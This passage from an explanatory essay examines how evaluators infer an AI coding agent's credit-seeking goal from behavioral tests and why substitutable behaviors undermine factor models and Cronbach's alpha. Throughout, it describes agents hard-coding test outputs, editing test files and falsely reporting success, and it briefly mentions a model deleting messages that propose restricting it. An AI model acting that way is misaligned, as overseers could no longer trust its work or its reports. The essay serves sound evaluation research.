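# Substitutable behaviors and the choice between reflective and formative measures of an AI system's goals

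## How a reflective factor model reads a battery of behavioral tests

Companies and government institutes test AI systems before and after release, and some of those tests measure what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. For example, an evaluator may want to know whether a coding agent (an AI system that edits files and runs commands on its own to finish programming work) aims to solve its task or to get credit for solving it. A goal here is a state of a system that leads it to choose whichever available behavior brings about a certain outcome. Nobody can yet reliably read such a state from a system's internals, so evaluators infer it from behavior. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) describes this kind of inference as a leading proposal for checking whether a deployed system is aligned, meaning roughly that its goals match what people want from it.

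Evaluators usually follow a procedure from psychology. They give many AI systems the same battery of different behavioral tests and ask whether one hidden variable explains the scores. To answer this, they use a factor model, a statistical tool that goes back to Charles Spearman's 1904 work on intelligence. A factor model suits behaviors that rise and fall together because they have a common cause. But behaviors that serve the same goal can also substitute for one another, since an agent with one way of getting credit may not need a second. Such substitutable behaviors may correlate weakly or even negatively, although a single goal causes them all. Whether a factor model would then miss the goal depends on the model's exact assumptions.

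### Why evaluators run more than one test

One bad act is weak evidence of a bad goal. *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gives the example of a model that deletes messages proposing to restrict it. That looks like self-preservation, but it could also come from conflicting instructions or a quirk of the scenario. In the underlying study, *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) built 11 test environments and ran 23 models through them more than 600,000 times in total, randomly switching 12 features of the environments on and off. Roughly half of the change in behavior came from features that ought to matter to a system with a goal of its own, such as a conflict between its aims and its operators' aims. The rest came from features like added instructions. UK AISI concedes that a different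 choice of features might have given a different split, so the exact proportion is not reliable. Still, someone who had seen only one deletion in one environment could not have told the two kinds of influence apart.

Evaluators use a battery of tests because a goal, if the system has one, should show up in many settings and in behaviors that look quite different on the surface, while the quirks of a particular test should mostly affect that test alone. *Position* (2026), which argues for behavioral tests of AI agents, calls the general task "policy inference" and lists objectives, constraints and heuristics as things an evaluator might infer. An evaluator could mistake a heuristic for a goal, since a crude habit such as always closing with an upbeat summary can produce the same false statement as a goal of getting credit.

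Some evidence suggests that the inference can work. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* tested agents built on language models, with 36 behavioral profiles over 17,400 episodes, and recovered their motivations from their actions with 98–100% accuracy. But the researchers had set those profiles in advance, and they chose language models partly because they hold a profile so consistently. An evaluator with a new coding agent has no such list of candidate motives and no known motives to check the inferences against.

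### Three ways to get credit for an unsolved task

Suppose the goal is to get credit for a programming task whether or not the code works. This goal is convenient to look for because automated tests do much of the grading in programming, and the agent can often access them. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave each agent a folder containing the problem statement, a solution template, a file of test cases and the script that runs them. The agent could open and edit all four. An agent without a working solution can then get credit in at least three ways.

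An AI system can hard-code a test's expected outputs by writing code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the listed answers instead of computing them with a general method. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes such shortcuts easy to catch by changing tests so that they contradict the instructions. In one example, the test requires a function to report that 7 is not a prime number. A correct function fails this test, but adding a special case for the input 7 makes it pass.

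It can alter the test file instead, changing the accepted answers or removing the checks that fail.

The agent can also leave the tests alone and falsely report success, which works whenever a person or grading model relies on the report without checking the work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 work reports from real sessions between developers and agents. They found that 162 of the reports, about 37%, had at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or did not support. Of 339 claims that agents took back after a user challenged them, 69% had overstated how well the task had gone. Either carelessness or deliberate deception could produce these false or unsupported statements.

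*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes current agents as still often hard-coding solutions to tests or exploiting the tests themselves. The rates vary greatly with the task. On 145 well-posed problems, the three commercial agents that Gabor and colleagues tested hard-coded answers at most 2.1% of the time. On nine problems whose tests reject some valid solutions, the same agents did so 22% to 44% of the time. Systems also differ in the method they favor. On one set of impossible tasks, Zhong and colleagues found that when Claude models cheated, they modified the tests more than 79% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 spread their cheating over four methods.

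### From scores to a hidden variable

An evaluator can record the share of runs in which a system hard-codes answers, the share in which it alters the test file, and the share in which it falsely reports success. Each share is an indicator, an observed score used as evidence about something not directly observed. Scoring a few dozen systems this way gives a table with one row per system and one column per behavior.

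The next step is to see which columns move together. For each pair of columns, we compute how far each system's score lies above or below the average in each column, multiply the two deviations, and average the products over all systems. The result is the covariance, which is positive if systems that score high on one behavior tend to score high on the other. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two columns' standard deviations gives the correlation, which lies between −1 and 1. A correlation of 0 means the columns have no straight-line relation.

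A hidden variable, or "latent variable", is a quantity that differs from system to system and that nobody measures directly. The analyst introduces it to explain the pattern of correlations. Here it would be the strength of the credit-seeking goal. In a reflective model, the hidden variable causes the indicators. *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools* (Avila, Stinson and colleagues, 2015) uses the example of melancholia, whose indicators include tiredness, depressed mood and disturbed sleep. If melancholia deepens, all of them should get worse at once. In a formative model, the indicators instead produce or make up the variable. *Three Cs in Measurement Models* (Bollen and Bauldry, 2011) gives the example of exposure to stress. A divorce or a change of job contributes to that exposure but is not an effect of it.

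People who study AI systems already reason in the reflective way, sometimes without a formal model. The Alignment Forum post *Why do models task game* examines acts that look like completing a task but don't complete it, such as hard-coding tests and falsely claiming to be done. It compares 20 models on how often they cheated on an impossible programming test and how often they made up the syntax of a command-line tool that does not exist. The two rates correlated significantly, though the extreme models accounted for most of the correlation. One explanation is a general propensity to bluff, which would be a hidden variable in the sense above. The post also suggests that some developers care about both faults and train against them, while others give them less priority. That would be a common cause too, but it would be a property of the developer rather than the model.

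### The one-factor model

A reflective model with a single hidden variable is a one-factor model. van Bork, Grasman and Waldorp (2016), in *Unidimensional factor models imply weaker partial correlations than zero-order correlations*, write it as

y_i = λ_i η + ε_i

Here y_i is a system's score on indicator i, measured from the average over all systems, and η (eta) is that system's value on the hidden variable. The loading λ_i (lambda) is how much the score rises when η rises by one unit, and ε_i (epsilon) is everything else that affects that score. For example, Gabor and colleagues found that Google's Gemini agent sometimes deleted the testing script when its solution was already correct, apparently because training had taught it to clean up after itself. A crude count of tampering with test files would include those deletions, even though they have nothing to do with seeking undeserved credit.

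The model also assumes that the ε terms are unrelated to η and to one another. Putting the equation in for two different indicators and multiplying out gives

Cov(y_i, y_j) = λ_i λ_j Var(η) + λ_i Cov(η, ε_j) + λ_j Cov(ε_i, η) + Cov(ε_i, ε_j)

By assumption the last three terms are zero, which leaves

Cov(y_i, y_j) = λ_i λ_j Var(η)

So two behaviors covary only through η, by an amount that depends on how strongly each responds to it and on Var(η), the variance of the hidden variable across systems. Correlations across systems therefore reflect only differences between systems. If every system tested had the goal to exactly the same degree, Var(η) would be zero and the behaviors would not covary, however strong the goal.

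Some invented numbers make this concrete. Rescale all the variables to have a variance of 1, so that covariances and correlations are the same thing, and let the loadings be 0.8 for hard-coding, 0.7 for altering the test file and 0.6 for false reports. The model then implies these correlations:

| Pair of behaviors | Product of loadings | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-coding and altering the test file | 0.8 × 0.7 | 0.56 |
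| Hard-coding and false reports | 0.8 × 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Altering the test file and false reports | 0.7 × 0.6 | 0.42 |

In practice the evaluator knows the correlations and has to calculate the loadings from them. With three indicators there are three correlations and three unknown loadings, and *Star graphs induce tetrad correlations* (Wermuth and Marchetti, 2013) gives the solution. If ρ₁₂ is the correlation between indicators 1 and 2, and so on, the first loading is √(ρ₁₂ρ₁₃/ρ₂₃). Here that is √(0.56 × 0.48/0.42) = 0.8, which matches the loading in the example.

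Evaluators who want a single figure for how well a battery hangs together often report Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency. For k indicators it is

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the indicators' variances / variance of their total)

The three variances in the example sum to 3. The variance of the total score is 3 plus twice the sum of the correlations, or 3 + 2 × 1.46 = 5.92. Alpha is therefore 1.5 × (1 − 3/5.92), about 0.74, which many researchers would accept for a short scale. Alpha depends on the covariances only through their sum, so it can't be used to tell whether one hidden variable produced them. Alpha is zero if the correlations average zero and negative if their average is negative.

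### Local independence and the positive manifold

Local independence is the assumption that indicators are unrelated among systems with the same value of the hidden variable. Edwards, Houts and Cai describe it causally, with the hidden variable as the only thing that makes the indicators covary. In the one-factor model, local independence holds if the ε terms are assumed to be fully independent, not merely uncorrelated, because only those terms still vary once η is fixed. For example, the correlation of 0.56 between hard-coding and altering the test file equals the part that runs through η (0.8 × 0.7), so no correlation remains once η is fixed.

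Holding another indicator fixed, instead of η, only weakens the correlation, because the indicator measures η with error. If the evaluator adjusts for false reports, the correlation between the other two behaviors falls from 0.56 to about 0.45. Van Bork and colleagues proved that under one factor, with normally distributed scores, adjusting for all the other indicators always shrinks the correlation between two indicators but never reduces it to zero.

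The positive manifold is the pattern in which all indicators, scored in the same direction, correlate positively. Under local independence, it appears only if the loadings share a sign, so that λ_i λ_j is positive for every pair. If higher scores mean more misconduct, a stronger credit-seeking goal must therefore raise the rate of all three behaviors. People who build reflective scales generally assume this, and according to Avila and colleagues they expect high positive correlations and treat the indicators as interchangeable.

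The result also holds when the relationship between the goal and a behavior is nonlinear. For example, the rate of hard-coding might stay near zero until the goal is fairly strong, then climb steeply and level off. Holland and Rosenbaum (1985), in *Conditional Association and Unidimensionality in Monotone Latent Variable Models IRT*, studied models with a single hidden variable, local independence, and responses that tend to rise, or at least not fall, as the hidden variable rises. They showed that every such model implies a strong form of positive dependence among the indicators, which rules out negative covariances.

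In the basic case, a short proof shows that two indicators can't have a negative covariance. Their covariance is the average covariance among systems that share the same η, plus the covariance between the two response curves, which give the expected scores at each level of η. Local independence makes the first term zero. For the second term, of any two systems, the one with the higher η has an expected score at least as high on both indicators, so the product of the two differences in expected score is never negative. The average of that product over random pairs of systems is twice the covariance of the curves, so the second term can't be negative either.

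The full theorem also applies within subgroups. If an evaluator selects only the systems with a given score on the remaining indicators, say those that falsely report success in a tenth of their runs, hard-coding and altering the test file still can't covary negatively under the model. A battery can therefore pass overall and fail within a subgroup. Rosenbaum (1984), in *Testing the Local Independence Assumption in Item Response Theory IRT*, had already proposed tests based on a result of this kind.

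The theorem constrains the data because it assumes that the response curves rise. Wermuth and Marchetti repeat a warning from Holland and Rosenbaum about models for categorical data. If the hidden variable can have enough levels and the response curves can rise and fall freely, local independence places no constraint on the data, so no result could count against the model.

### The sign rule and the tetrads

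A negative correlation is not always a problem for the model, because it may come from the way somebody kept score. An evaluator who records honest reports instead of false ones turns the loading of 0.6 into −0.6, and the three correlations become 0.56, −0.48 and −0.42. Nothing about the systems has changed. What the evaluator needs is a check that doesn't depend on the direction of scoring, and with three indicators there is one. Multiply the three correlations:

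ρ₁₂ × ρ₁₃ × ρ₂₃ = (λ₁λ₂)(λ₁λ₃)(λ₂λ₃) = (λ₁λ₂λ₃)²

The right-hand side is a square, so the product of the three correlations cannot be negative. Reverse-scoring an indicator flips the sign of two correlations and leaves the product unchanged. If none of the correlations is zero, either all three are positive or exactly two are negative. In the second case, reversing the indicator shared by the two negative correlations makes all three positive. Van Bork and colleagues point out that a single factor cannot produce one negative and two positive correlations. For the same reason, it cannot produce three negative correlations. If hard-coding, altering the test file and false reporting all correlated negatively with one another, no set of loadings in a one-factor model could reproduce those correlations.

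The rule applies to true correlations, but an evaluator has only estimates. With 20 systems, the standard error of a correlation near zero is roughly 0.23, so a weak positive correlation can easily come out negative by chance. A forbidden pattern of small correlations from a small battery is therefore weak evidence against the model.

A reflective model can fail even when the correlations have an allowed pattern of signs. Wermuth and Marchetti give an example in which three indicators have positive correlations of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. The formula for the first loading yields √(0.6 × 0.5/0.1), about 1.73, but a loading here is a correlation between the indicator and η, so it cannot exceed 1. Statisticians call this a Heywood case. Cronbach's alpha for the same indicators would be 0.67, which most readers would consider passable for a scale.

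A fourth indicator allows a sharper test. Under one factor, ρ₁₂ρ₃₄, ρ₁₃ρ₂₄ and ρ₁₄ρ₂₃ must all be equal, because each is the product of the same four loadings. The difference between two of these products is called a tetrad, so under the one-factor model every tetrad must be zero. Suppose the evaluator adds a test of whether the agent opens a file of secret answers, with a loading of 0.5. Its correlations with the other three behaviors are then 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30, and the products are 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42, each of which is 0.168. The tetrad test depends on the sizes of the correlations as well as their signs, so a battery whose correlations are all positive can still fail it.

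Even if a battery passes all these checks, something other than a goal may explain its correlations. Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, lists some of the alternatives: indicators that influence each other directly, a second hidden variable that the analyst left out, or a shared method of testing. A shared method is a concern for coding agents because, if all the tests use the same kind of impossible task, a system that keeps working for longer gets more chances to commit every one of the behaviors. Edwards and Bagozzi (2000), in *On the Nature and Direction of Relationships Between Constructs and Measures*, allow only tentative conclusions from covariances, because many causal structures can fit the same pattern.

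They add that imperfect reflective measures can depart from the expected pattern, so a failed check is not decisive either. Coding agents give a particular reason to expect failed checks. Local independence rules out direct effects of one behavior on another, but an agent that has just rewritten the test file so that its code passes has little left to gain from hard-coding the answers.

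## Substitutable behaviors and the correlations they produce

An agent that rewrites a test file instead of hard-coding the answers has substituted one behavior for another. The term comes from economics, where two brands of cola are substitutes because people buy more of one when the price of the other goes up. Printers and ink are complements because people buy less ink when printers get more expensive. The same idea applies to behaviors if we replace a higher price with anything that makes a behavior less attractive, such as more effort or a greater chance of failure. Two behaviors are substitutes for a system if making one less attractive leads the system to do more of the other while its goal stays the same. They are complements if the system does less of the other, and independent if the other doesn't change.

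Green and Freed, in *The Substitutability of Reinforcers*, apply this to rewards and describe a continuum. Rewards at one end serve much the same purpose, and people and animals readily trade one for another. Rewards at the other end are ones they consume together in a nearly fixed proportion.

Perfect substitutes replace each other at a constant rate. If amounts x₁ and x₂ of two behaviors earn an agent credit of a₁x₁ + a₂x₂, then a₁/a₂ units of the second behavior always make up for losing one unit of the first. For perfect complements, credit depends on the smaller of x₁/a₁ and x₂/a₂, so more of one behavior is useless without more of the other. Partial substitutes lie in between. If the grade depends only on visible tests, hard-coding the answers and altering the test file are close to perfect substitutes, since either makes the tests pass. A false report is only a partial substitute for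 them, because it can't change a grading script's result.

False reports can also be complements to cheating. An agent that has accomplished nothing can claim success instead of tampering with the tests, but one that has already tampered may need a misleading report to keep the credit. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave seven models 20 small Python tasks, each with one test that contradicted the written specification, and ran every model 120 times. Five of the models cheated, in a total of 467 episodes. Two AI judges read those episodes and agreed that in 101 of them the model's report falsely presented the code as following the specification. The two Claude models never cheated, and they told the user about the contradictory test in 238 of their 240 episodes. Misleading reports often accompanied cheating, but not always. Kimi K3 cheated 83 times and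 at least partly disclosed it every time.

The same two behaviors can therefore be substitutes on one task and complements on another. Substitution can produce a negative correlation across a battery, but it is defined by what one system would do if its circumstances changed, whereas the correlation compares different systems in the same circumstances.

### Two meanings of "interchangeable"

Most goals have several means, and psychologists call all the means to one goal its "equifinality set". Etkin (2023), in *Variety among Means*, applies the term to the products, services and behaviors people choose to advance a goal. The means in such a set are at least roughly interchangeable for the agent, because any of them can advance the goal.

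People who build tests also call indicators interchangeable, but they mean that the person measuring can swap one for another. Bollen and Bauldry explain that if one hidden variable causes all the indicators, dropping an indicator doesn't change how the others relate to each other or to the hidden variable. An evaluator with ten equally good indicators could use any four of them and still measure the same thing, only less precisely.

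The two meanings are easy to confuse, and for substitutable behaviors they conflict. Suppose altering the test file works exactly as well for an agent as hard-coding the answers. The agent has no reason to do both, so an evaluator who looks only for hard-coding can miss every agent that settled on altering the test file. The exception is an agent that picks one of the two methods at random on each new task. Over enough tasks, that agent would use both, and either one could then serve as an indicator of the goal.

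### Why a system uses one route and not another

One behavior is often enough to achieve a goal on a given occasion. In the experiment by Ozer and Nti, Qwen3.7-Plus cheated in 83 of its 120 episodes, editing the test file in 18 and rewriting its solution to fit the bad test in 65. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 78, editing the file in 9 and rewriting the solution in 69. No episode was counted under both behaviors. We would expect this if one cheat is enough, but the counts would look the same if each episode had been assigned to only one category. Taken at face value, the counts imply a correlation between the two behaviors of about −0.46 across Qwen's episodes and −0.33 across DeepSeek's.

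An agent can also earn credit by doing the task honestly, so one that can solve the task has less need to cheat, whatever its goal. This is one reason evaluators use impossible tasks, which no agent can solve honestly.

A shared budget has a similar effect. Zhong and colleagues let agents take at most 50 turns on their larger programming tasks, and a turn used for one trick can't be used for another. Biologists reason the same way about energy, which an animal can put into growth, reproduction or survival. But a budget makes behaviors compete even if they serve different goals. For example, an agent short of turns has to choose between cheating and reading the documentation. So a negative correlation that comes from a budget is not evidence that two behaviors share a goal.

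Training can also leave a system with a habit. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built an arithmetic puzzle in which a model has to combine some given numbers to reach a target. The model could cheat by rewriting the file that checks the answer, or by changing the puzzle, for example by replacing the target with a number it could reach. They compared two models that had learned to cheat:

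- A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model first trained on about 15,600 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini, roughly 1.2% of which cheated. It then went through reinforcement learning, which rewarded it whenever the check passed. It ended up cheating on 96% of puzzles, always by rewriting the checking file and never by changing the target.
- A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model went through the reinforcement learning only. It cheated on 61% of puzzles, always by changing the target and never by touching the checking file.

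The researchers suggest that the examples taught the larger model a particular way to cheat, and o4-mini had sometimes cheated by altering the check. But the two models differ in size as well as training, so the comparison can't establish the cause. Commercial models also tend to cheat in particular ways. Claude models, for example, tend to edit the tests. When Zhong and colleagues changed only one expected value in a test, OpenAI's models mostly wrote a special case.

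A habit may not change at all when the behavior becomes harder. If somebody locked the checking file, the larger Qwen model might start changing the target, or it might stop cheating. The two routes would be substitutes for that model only in the first case. Scores from a battery look the same either way, so distinguishing the two cases requires an experiment that blocks a route.

### An example with 120 systems

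Suppose an evaluator gives 120 coding agents an impossible task. Sixty of them have the goal of getting credit whether or not the code works. Of these, 20 hard-code the answers, 20 alter the test file and 20 falsely report success, with no overlap. The other 60 agents lack this goal and do none of these things. The numbers are invented, and the calculations that follow don't come from a published study.

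| Group | Agents | Hard-codes | Alters tests | False report | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the goal, hard-codes | 20 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Has the goal, alters tests | 20 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Has the goal, reports falsely | 20 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Does not have the goal | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each behavior has a mean of 20/120, or 1/6, and a variance of 1/6 × 5/6 = 5/36. Since no agent shows two behaviors, the product of any two scores is zero, and the covariance is 0 − (1/6)² = −1/36. Dividing by the variance gives a correlation of −1/5, or −0.2, for every pair of behaviors.

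Among the 60 goal-holders alone, each behavior has a mean of 1/3 and a variance of 2/9, and each pair has a covariance of −1/9, so the correlation is −0.5. Three indicators can't all correlate more negatively than that, because the variance of their total would be negative. The agents without the goal bring the correlation closer to zero, since they score low on all three behaviors.

Cronbach's alpha is even worse. The three variances sum to 15/36. The total score is 1 for half of the agents and 0 for the other half, so its variance is 1/4, or 9/36. Alpha is therefore 3/2 × (1 − 15/9) = −1.0. Most researchers who saw this value would suspect a scoring error or throw out the scale. But the total score is 1 for every goal-holder and 0 for every other agent, so it identifies all 60 goal-holders without error.

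The sum could make errors in a less simple example. If some agents without the goal reported success out of carelessness, the sum would count them as goal-holders. If 20 more goal-holders used a fourth route that the evaluator hadn't thought of, the sum would miss them. Alpha can't reveal the missing route, and in this example it wrongly indicates a problem with a battery that works perfectly.

The same calculation works for any number of routes. If a share p of the systems have the goal and they divide equally among K routes, each behavior has a mean of p/K and a variance of (p/K)(1 − p/K), and each pair has a covariance of −(p/K)². The correlation is

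r = −p/(K − p)

With p = 1/2 and K = 3 this is −0.2, as before. The correlation is always negative, but it approaches zero as the number of routes grows. With ten routes and the same share of goal-holders, it is about −0.05. With 120 systems, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.09, so the evaluator couldn't tell these ten behaviors from ten unrelated ones.

Alpha is −p/(1 − p), regardless of the number of routes. It is −1 if half of the systems have the goal and −9 if 90% do. So the battery looks worse when the goal is more common, although the sum is equally accurate in both cases.

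This is consistent with Holland and Rosenbaum's theorem, which rules out negative covariances for models with rising response curves and local independence. The example has rising response curves but lacks local independence. Having the goal raises the chance of each behavior from 0 to 1/3, and each behavior correlates with the goal at about 0.45. If local independence held, two behaviors would correlate at 0.45 × 0.45, or about +0.2, but they correlate at −0.2. The difference between goal-holders and other agents contributes +1/36 to the covariance, while competition between routes among goal-holders, which local independence would rule out, contributes −2/36.

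### What a factor analysis makes of the data

With only two routes, a one-factor model can reproduce the correlation but leads to the wrong interpretation of it. Suppose 30 agents with the goal hard-code, another 30 with the goal alter the test file, and 60 agents without the goal do neither. The correlation between the two behaviors is −1/3, so their loadings must have opposite signs, for example 0.58 and −0.58. The analyst would conclude that a single trait runs from hard-coding to altering tests, and might name it something like "works in the code rather than the tests".

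An analyst who follows the usual advice would then reverse-score one of the behaviors to make the correlation positive. Half of the agents with the goal now get the highest score, the other half get the lowest, and all the agents without the goal fall in the middle, so the score has exactly zero correlation with the goal. It measures which route an agent takes, but the evaluator wanted to know whether the agent had the goal.

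With three routes, the one-factor model has no solution in real loadings. The product of the three correlations is −0.008, which violates the sign rule. Equivalently, the square of the first loading would have to be (−0.2 × −0.2)/(−0.2) = −0.2. Reverse-scoring can't fix this. An analyst who knows the rule can at least see that one factor with locally independent indicators is the wrong model.

Many analysts would instead look at principal components, which are weighted sums of the indicators ranked by how much variance they capture. In this example, the first two components each have a variance of 1.2, and both contrast some routes with others. The third is the plain sum, with a variance of 0.6. A common rule of thumb is to keep components with a variance above 1. An analyst who followed it would keep the two that describe how agents cheat and discard the one that shows whether they cheat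 at all.

A fourth route makes the tetrad test possible, but the test would not detect the problem. If the 60 goal-holders divide equally among four routes, all six correlations are −1/7. Each of the three products in the tetrad test is then 1/49, so every tetrad is zero, as a one-factor model requires. An evaluator who checks only the tetrads would wrongly accept the model. The sign rule still rejects it, because any three of the behaviors have negative correlations with one another.

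The most damaging mistake is probably also the most routine. People who build scales often drop any item that doesn't correlate with the total of the others. In the example with three routes, each behavior correlates at −0.32 with the sum of the other two, so all three look like bad items. If the analyst drops one, alpha for the remaining two is −0.5, so the scale still looks faulty. If the analyst then drops another, the one behavior left identifies only 20 of the 60 goal-holders, whereas the original three identified all 60 without error.

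Bollen and Bauldry recommend a thought experiment that would have prevented this before anyone calculated a correlation. The researcher imagines a change in the hidden variable and considers whether all the indicators should change with it. If one agent in the example acquired the goal, only one of its three scores would change, so the analyst would have no reason to expect the behaviors to rise and fall together.

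### When the correlations turn positive

In real batteries, systems can differ in how strong a goal is and can divide their efforts among several routes. Both matter for the correlations. Let G be the strength of a system's goal, measured as the total amount of credit-seeking it does, with mean μ and standard deviation σ across systems. Let S_j be the share of that total that goes to route j. The amount of behavior j is then

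x_j = S_j G

Each system's shares add up to 1, so for a given G, one more unit of one behavior means one less unit of the others combined. The routes are therefore perfect substitutes within each system by construction.

To get a formula, suppose that the shares are independent of G and follow a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for shares that add up to 1. "Symmetric" means that no route is more popular than another on average. The distribution has one parameter, the total concentration α₀ (unrelated to Cronbach's alpha). Nearly every system puts all its effort into a single route if α₀ is close to 0 and splits its effort evenly if α₀ is large.

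For two different routes i and j, the average of S_i S_j under this distribution is α₀/(K²(α₀ + 1)). The average of G² is μ² + σ², and the average amount of each behavior is μ/K. Therefore

Cov(x_i, x_j) = α₀(μ² + σ²)/(K²(α₀ + 1)) − μ²/K²

which simplifies to

Cov(x_i, x_j) = (α₀σ² − μ²)/(K²(α₀ + 1))

The denominator is always positive, so the covariance has the same sign as the numerator. It is negative if α₀ is less than (μ/σ)², zero if the two are equal, and positive if α₀ is greater.

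Systems with a stronger goal do more of every behavior, which pushes the correlations up, while differences in the systems' favorite routes push the correlations down, because a system that favors one behavior does less of the others. Correlations turn positive once the differences in strength outweigh the differences in routes. For example, if μ is 10 and σ is 5, the turning point is (10/5)² = 4. If the systems were more alike in goal strength, with σ at 2, the turning point would be 25, so they would have to divide their effort in nearly the same way before the behaviors correlated positively.

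For three routes with μ = 10 and σ = 5, the correlation works out to (α₀ − 4)/(α₀ + 11):

| α₀ | Standard deviation of a route's share | Correlation between two routes |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.47 | −0.36 |
| 1 | 0.33 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 19 | 0.11 | 0.50 |

The example with 120 systems is the extreme case in which α₀ approaches 0 and G is either 0 or 1.

The case with α₀ = 19 shows that positive correlations are not enough to establish that a battery is reflective. Among systems with the same goal strength G, the three behaviors correlate at −0.5, which violates local independence. Across all systems, however, they correlate at 0.5, a one-factor model fits perfectly with loadings of about 0.71, and alpha is an acceptable 0.75, so an evaluator would naturally take this for a sound reflective battery. The evaluator can't detect the violation by comparing systems with equal G,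 because nobody has measured G. Alpha also understates the quality of the total score, which equals G exactly in this model.

In Ozer and Nti's data, the correlation between editing the test file and rewriting the solution depends heavily on which models are included. Among the five models that cheated, the number of episodes in which a model did one correlates at about −0.78 with the number in which it did the other. Adding the two Claude models, which did neither, changes the correlation to 0.05. These samples are tiny, and the cheating may not come from a fixed goal. When Ozer and Nti added one sentence telling the models to put the specification ahead of the tests, none of the seven cheated in 280 further episodes.

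Biologists encounter this problem when they study trade-offs in animals. Under evolutionary theory, animals that put more into reproduction should live shorter lives, but field studies often fail to find this. *Intraspecific Variation in Parental Care May Reflect Variation in Parental Quality* (2024) cites one meta-analysis that found little or no evidence for such trade-offs in observed traits, and another that found an overall positive genetic correlation between survival and other traits. This may be because some animals acquire more food than others and can put more into everything. Van Noordwijk and de Jong proposed a model of this kind, in which a trade-off shows up only if animals differ more in how they allocate resources than in how much they acquire. This is the same comparison as between α₀ and (μ/σ)².

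Their model and the formula above both assume that allocation is independent of acquisition. According to the review *How much energetic trade‐offs limit selection?* (2021), this assumption is too restrictive for the variety of strategies found in nature. It may well be too restrictive for AI systems. A system with a weak goal might use only false reports, which take little effort, while one with a strong goal might try every behavior available. Or training that strengthens the goal might also entrench a single habit, as it may have done in the larger Qwen model.

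Whether the weaker or the stronger systems spread their effort can change the sign of the correlation. With three routes again, suppose half the systems have a goal strength of 5 and half have 15, which keeps μ at 10 and σ at 5. If the weaker systems split their effort evenly and the stronger ones each stick to one route, with equal numbers on each route, the behaviors correlate at −0.35. If instead the stronger systems split evenly and the weaker ones each stick to one route, the correlation is +0.25. Both cases have the same average goal strength, spread and mix of shares, so an evaluator couldn't predict the sign from these without knowing which systems spread their effort.

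## Evidence of substitution in people, animals and states

Psychologists, behavior analysts and political scientists have studied behaviors that may replace one another. Some inferred substitution from weak or negative correlations in surveys and records. Others made one behavior stop working and watched whether people turned to another. These interventions are far more convincing evidence, because a weak correlation can also come from badly worded questions, rare events or a second goal.

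### Goals with several means

Goal systems theory, which Arie Kruglanski and colleagues set out in 2002, is a general account of how people choose among means. Schiavone (2019) explains that goals are desired end states that guide action, means are the strategies or opportunities for reaching them, and each person's goals and means form a network. One means can serve several goals. For example, cycling to work can save money and improve fitness.

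*The multifinality constraints effect* (Köpetz, Faber and colleagues, 2011) reports five experiments in which people with several active goals considered fewer means to any one of them, because they looked for means that would advance all their goals at once. Someone who is only hungry might order almost anything on a menu, while someone who also wants to lose weight and save money might consider two dishes. A second goal might also shorten the list just by taking up attention. The experiments concern how people choose among means, so they don't establish that someone who loses one means will take up another.

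The narrowing could raise or lower the correlations. If all the hungry people are also short of money, they may all pick the same cheap dish, and ordering it would be a good indicator of hunger. If their other goals differ, they will order different dishes, and ordering one dish will correlate negatively with ordering the others.

A drawback can even make a means look better. In *Counterfinality*, Schumpe, Bélanger and colleagues (2018) found that the more pain people felt while getting a tattoo, the more useful they thought it was for goals like being unique or showing off. This is a correlation, and people may have rated the tattoo as more useful to justify the pain, but four further studies also supported the effect. If the effect is real, adding a drawback to a behavior won't always make people switch to a substitute.

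### Coping questionnaires

Psychologists often measure how people cope with stress by giving them a list of responses and asking which ones they used. Andrew Billings and Rudolf Moos published an early questionnaire of this kind in 1981. According to *A Critical Survey of Coping Instruments* (Schwarzer and Schwarzer, 1996), members of 194 families named a recent crisis and answered yes or no to 19 statements about how they had dealt with it. Billings and Moos sorted the statements by method (active thinking, active behavior or avoidance) and by whether the response was aimed at the problem or at the person's emotions.

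Only some of the resulting scales had satisfactory internal consistency. Billings and Moos argued that internal consistency has an upper limit in coping scales, because if one response relieves the stress, the person has less need for the others. The items therefore can't all correlate highly. The same reasoning applies to the example with 120 systems, where alpha was −1 although the total score was perfect.

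Billings and Moos offered substitution as an explanation for modest correlations, but they didn't take a coping response away from anyone, and there are several other explanations. Schwarzer and Schwarzer point out that a surgery patient has to prepare, undergo the operation and then recover, and may need a different response at each stage. Patients who answer at different stages would report different responses even if no response ever replaced another. The items may also be poor. When Billings and Moos tried a longer version on 424 people with depression, with a four-point scale instead of yes or no, its internal consistency was still unsatisfactory.

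Carver, Scheier and Weintraub (1989), in *Assessing Coping Strategies*, fault the wording of many items. One widely used questionnaire asks whether the person "took a big chance or did something risky". A yes could mean driving recklessly to avoid thinking about the problem or trying a long shot to solve it. Two people who both say yes may therefore have had different goals, which would weaken the item's correlations with everything else. Carver and his coauthors also cite earlier work in which some kinds of emotion-focused coping correlated negatively. Substitution could produce that result, but so could differences in people's goals. Their own inventory has 13 separate scales.

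Carver and colleagues treat the mental disengagement scale differently from the others because it covers such varied activities, including daydreaming, sleeping, watching television and anything else that takes a person's mind off a problem. They suggest thinking of it as a "multiple act criterion", a total over different acts, rather than a single class of behavior. Someone who escapes into television all evening may have no need to daydream, but either activity should count as mental disengagement.

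The substitution argument also depends on the first response working. A person whose first response fails may try three more, and a questionnaire about the whole crisis would record all four. People with the worst crises might then score high on every item, which would raise the correlations between items even if the responses were substitutes.

### Lateness, absence and quitting

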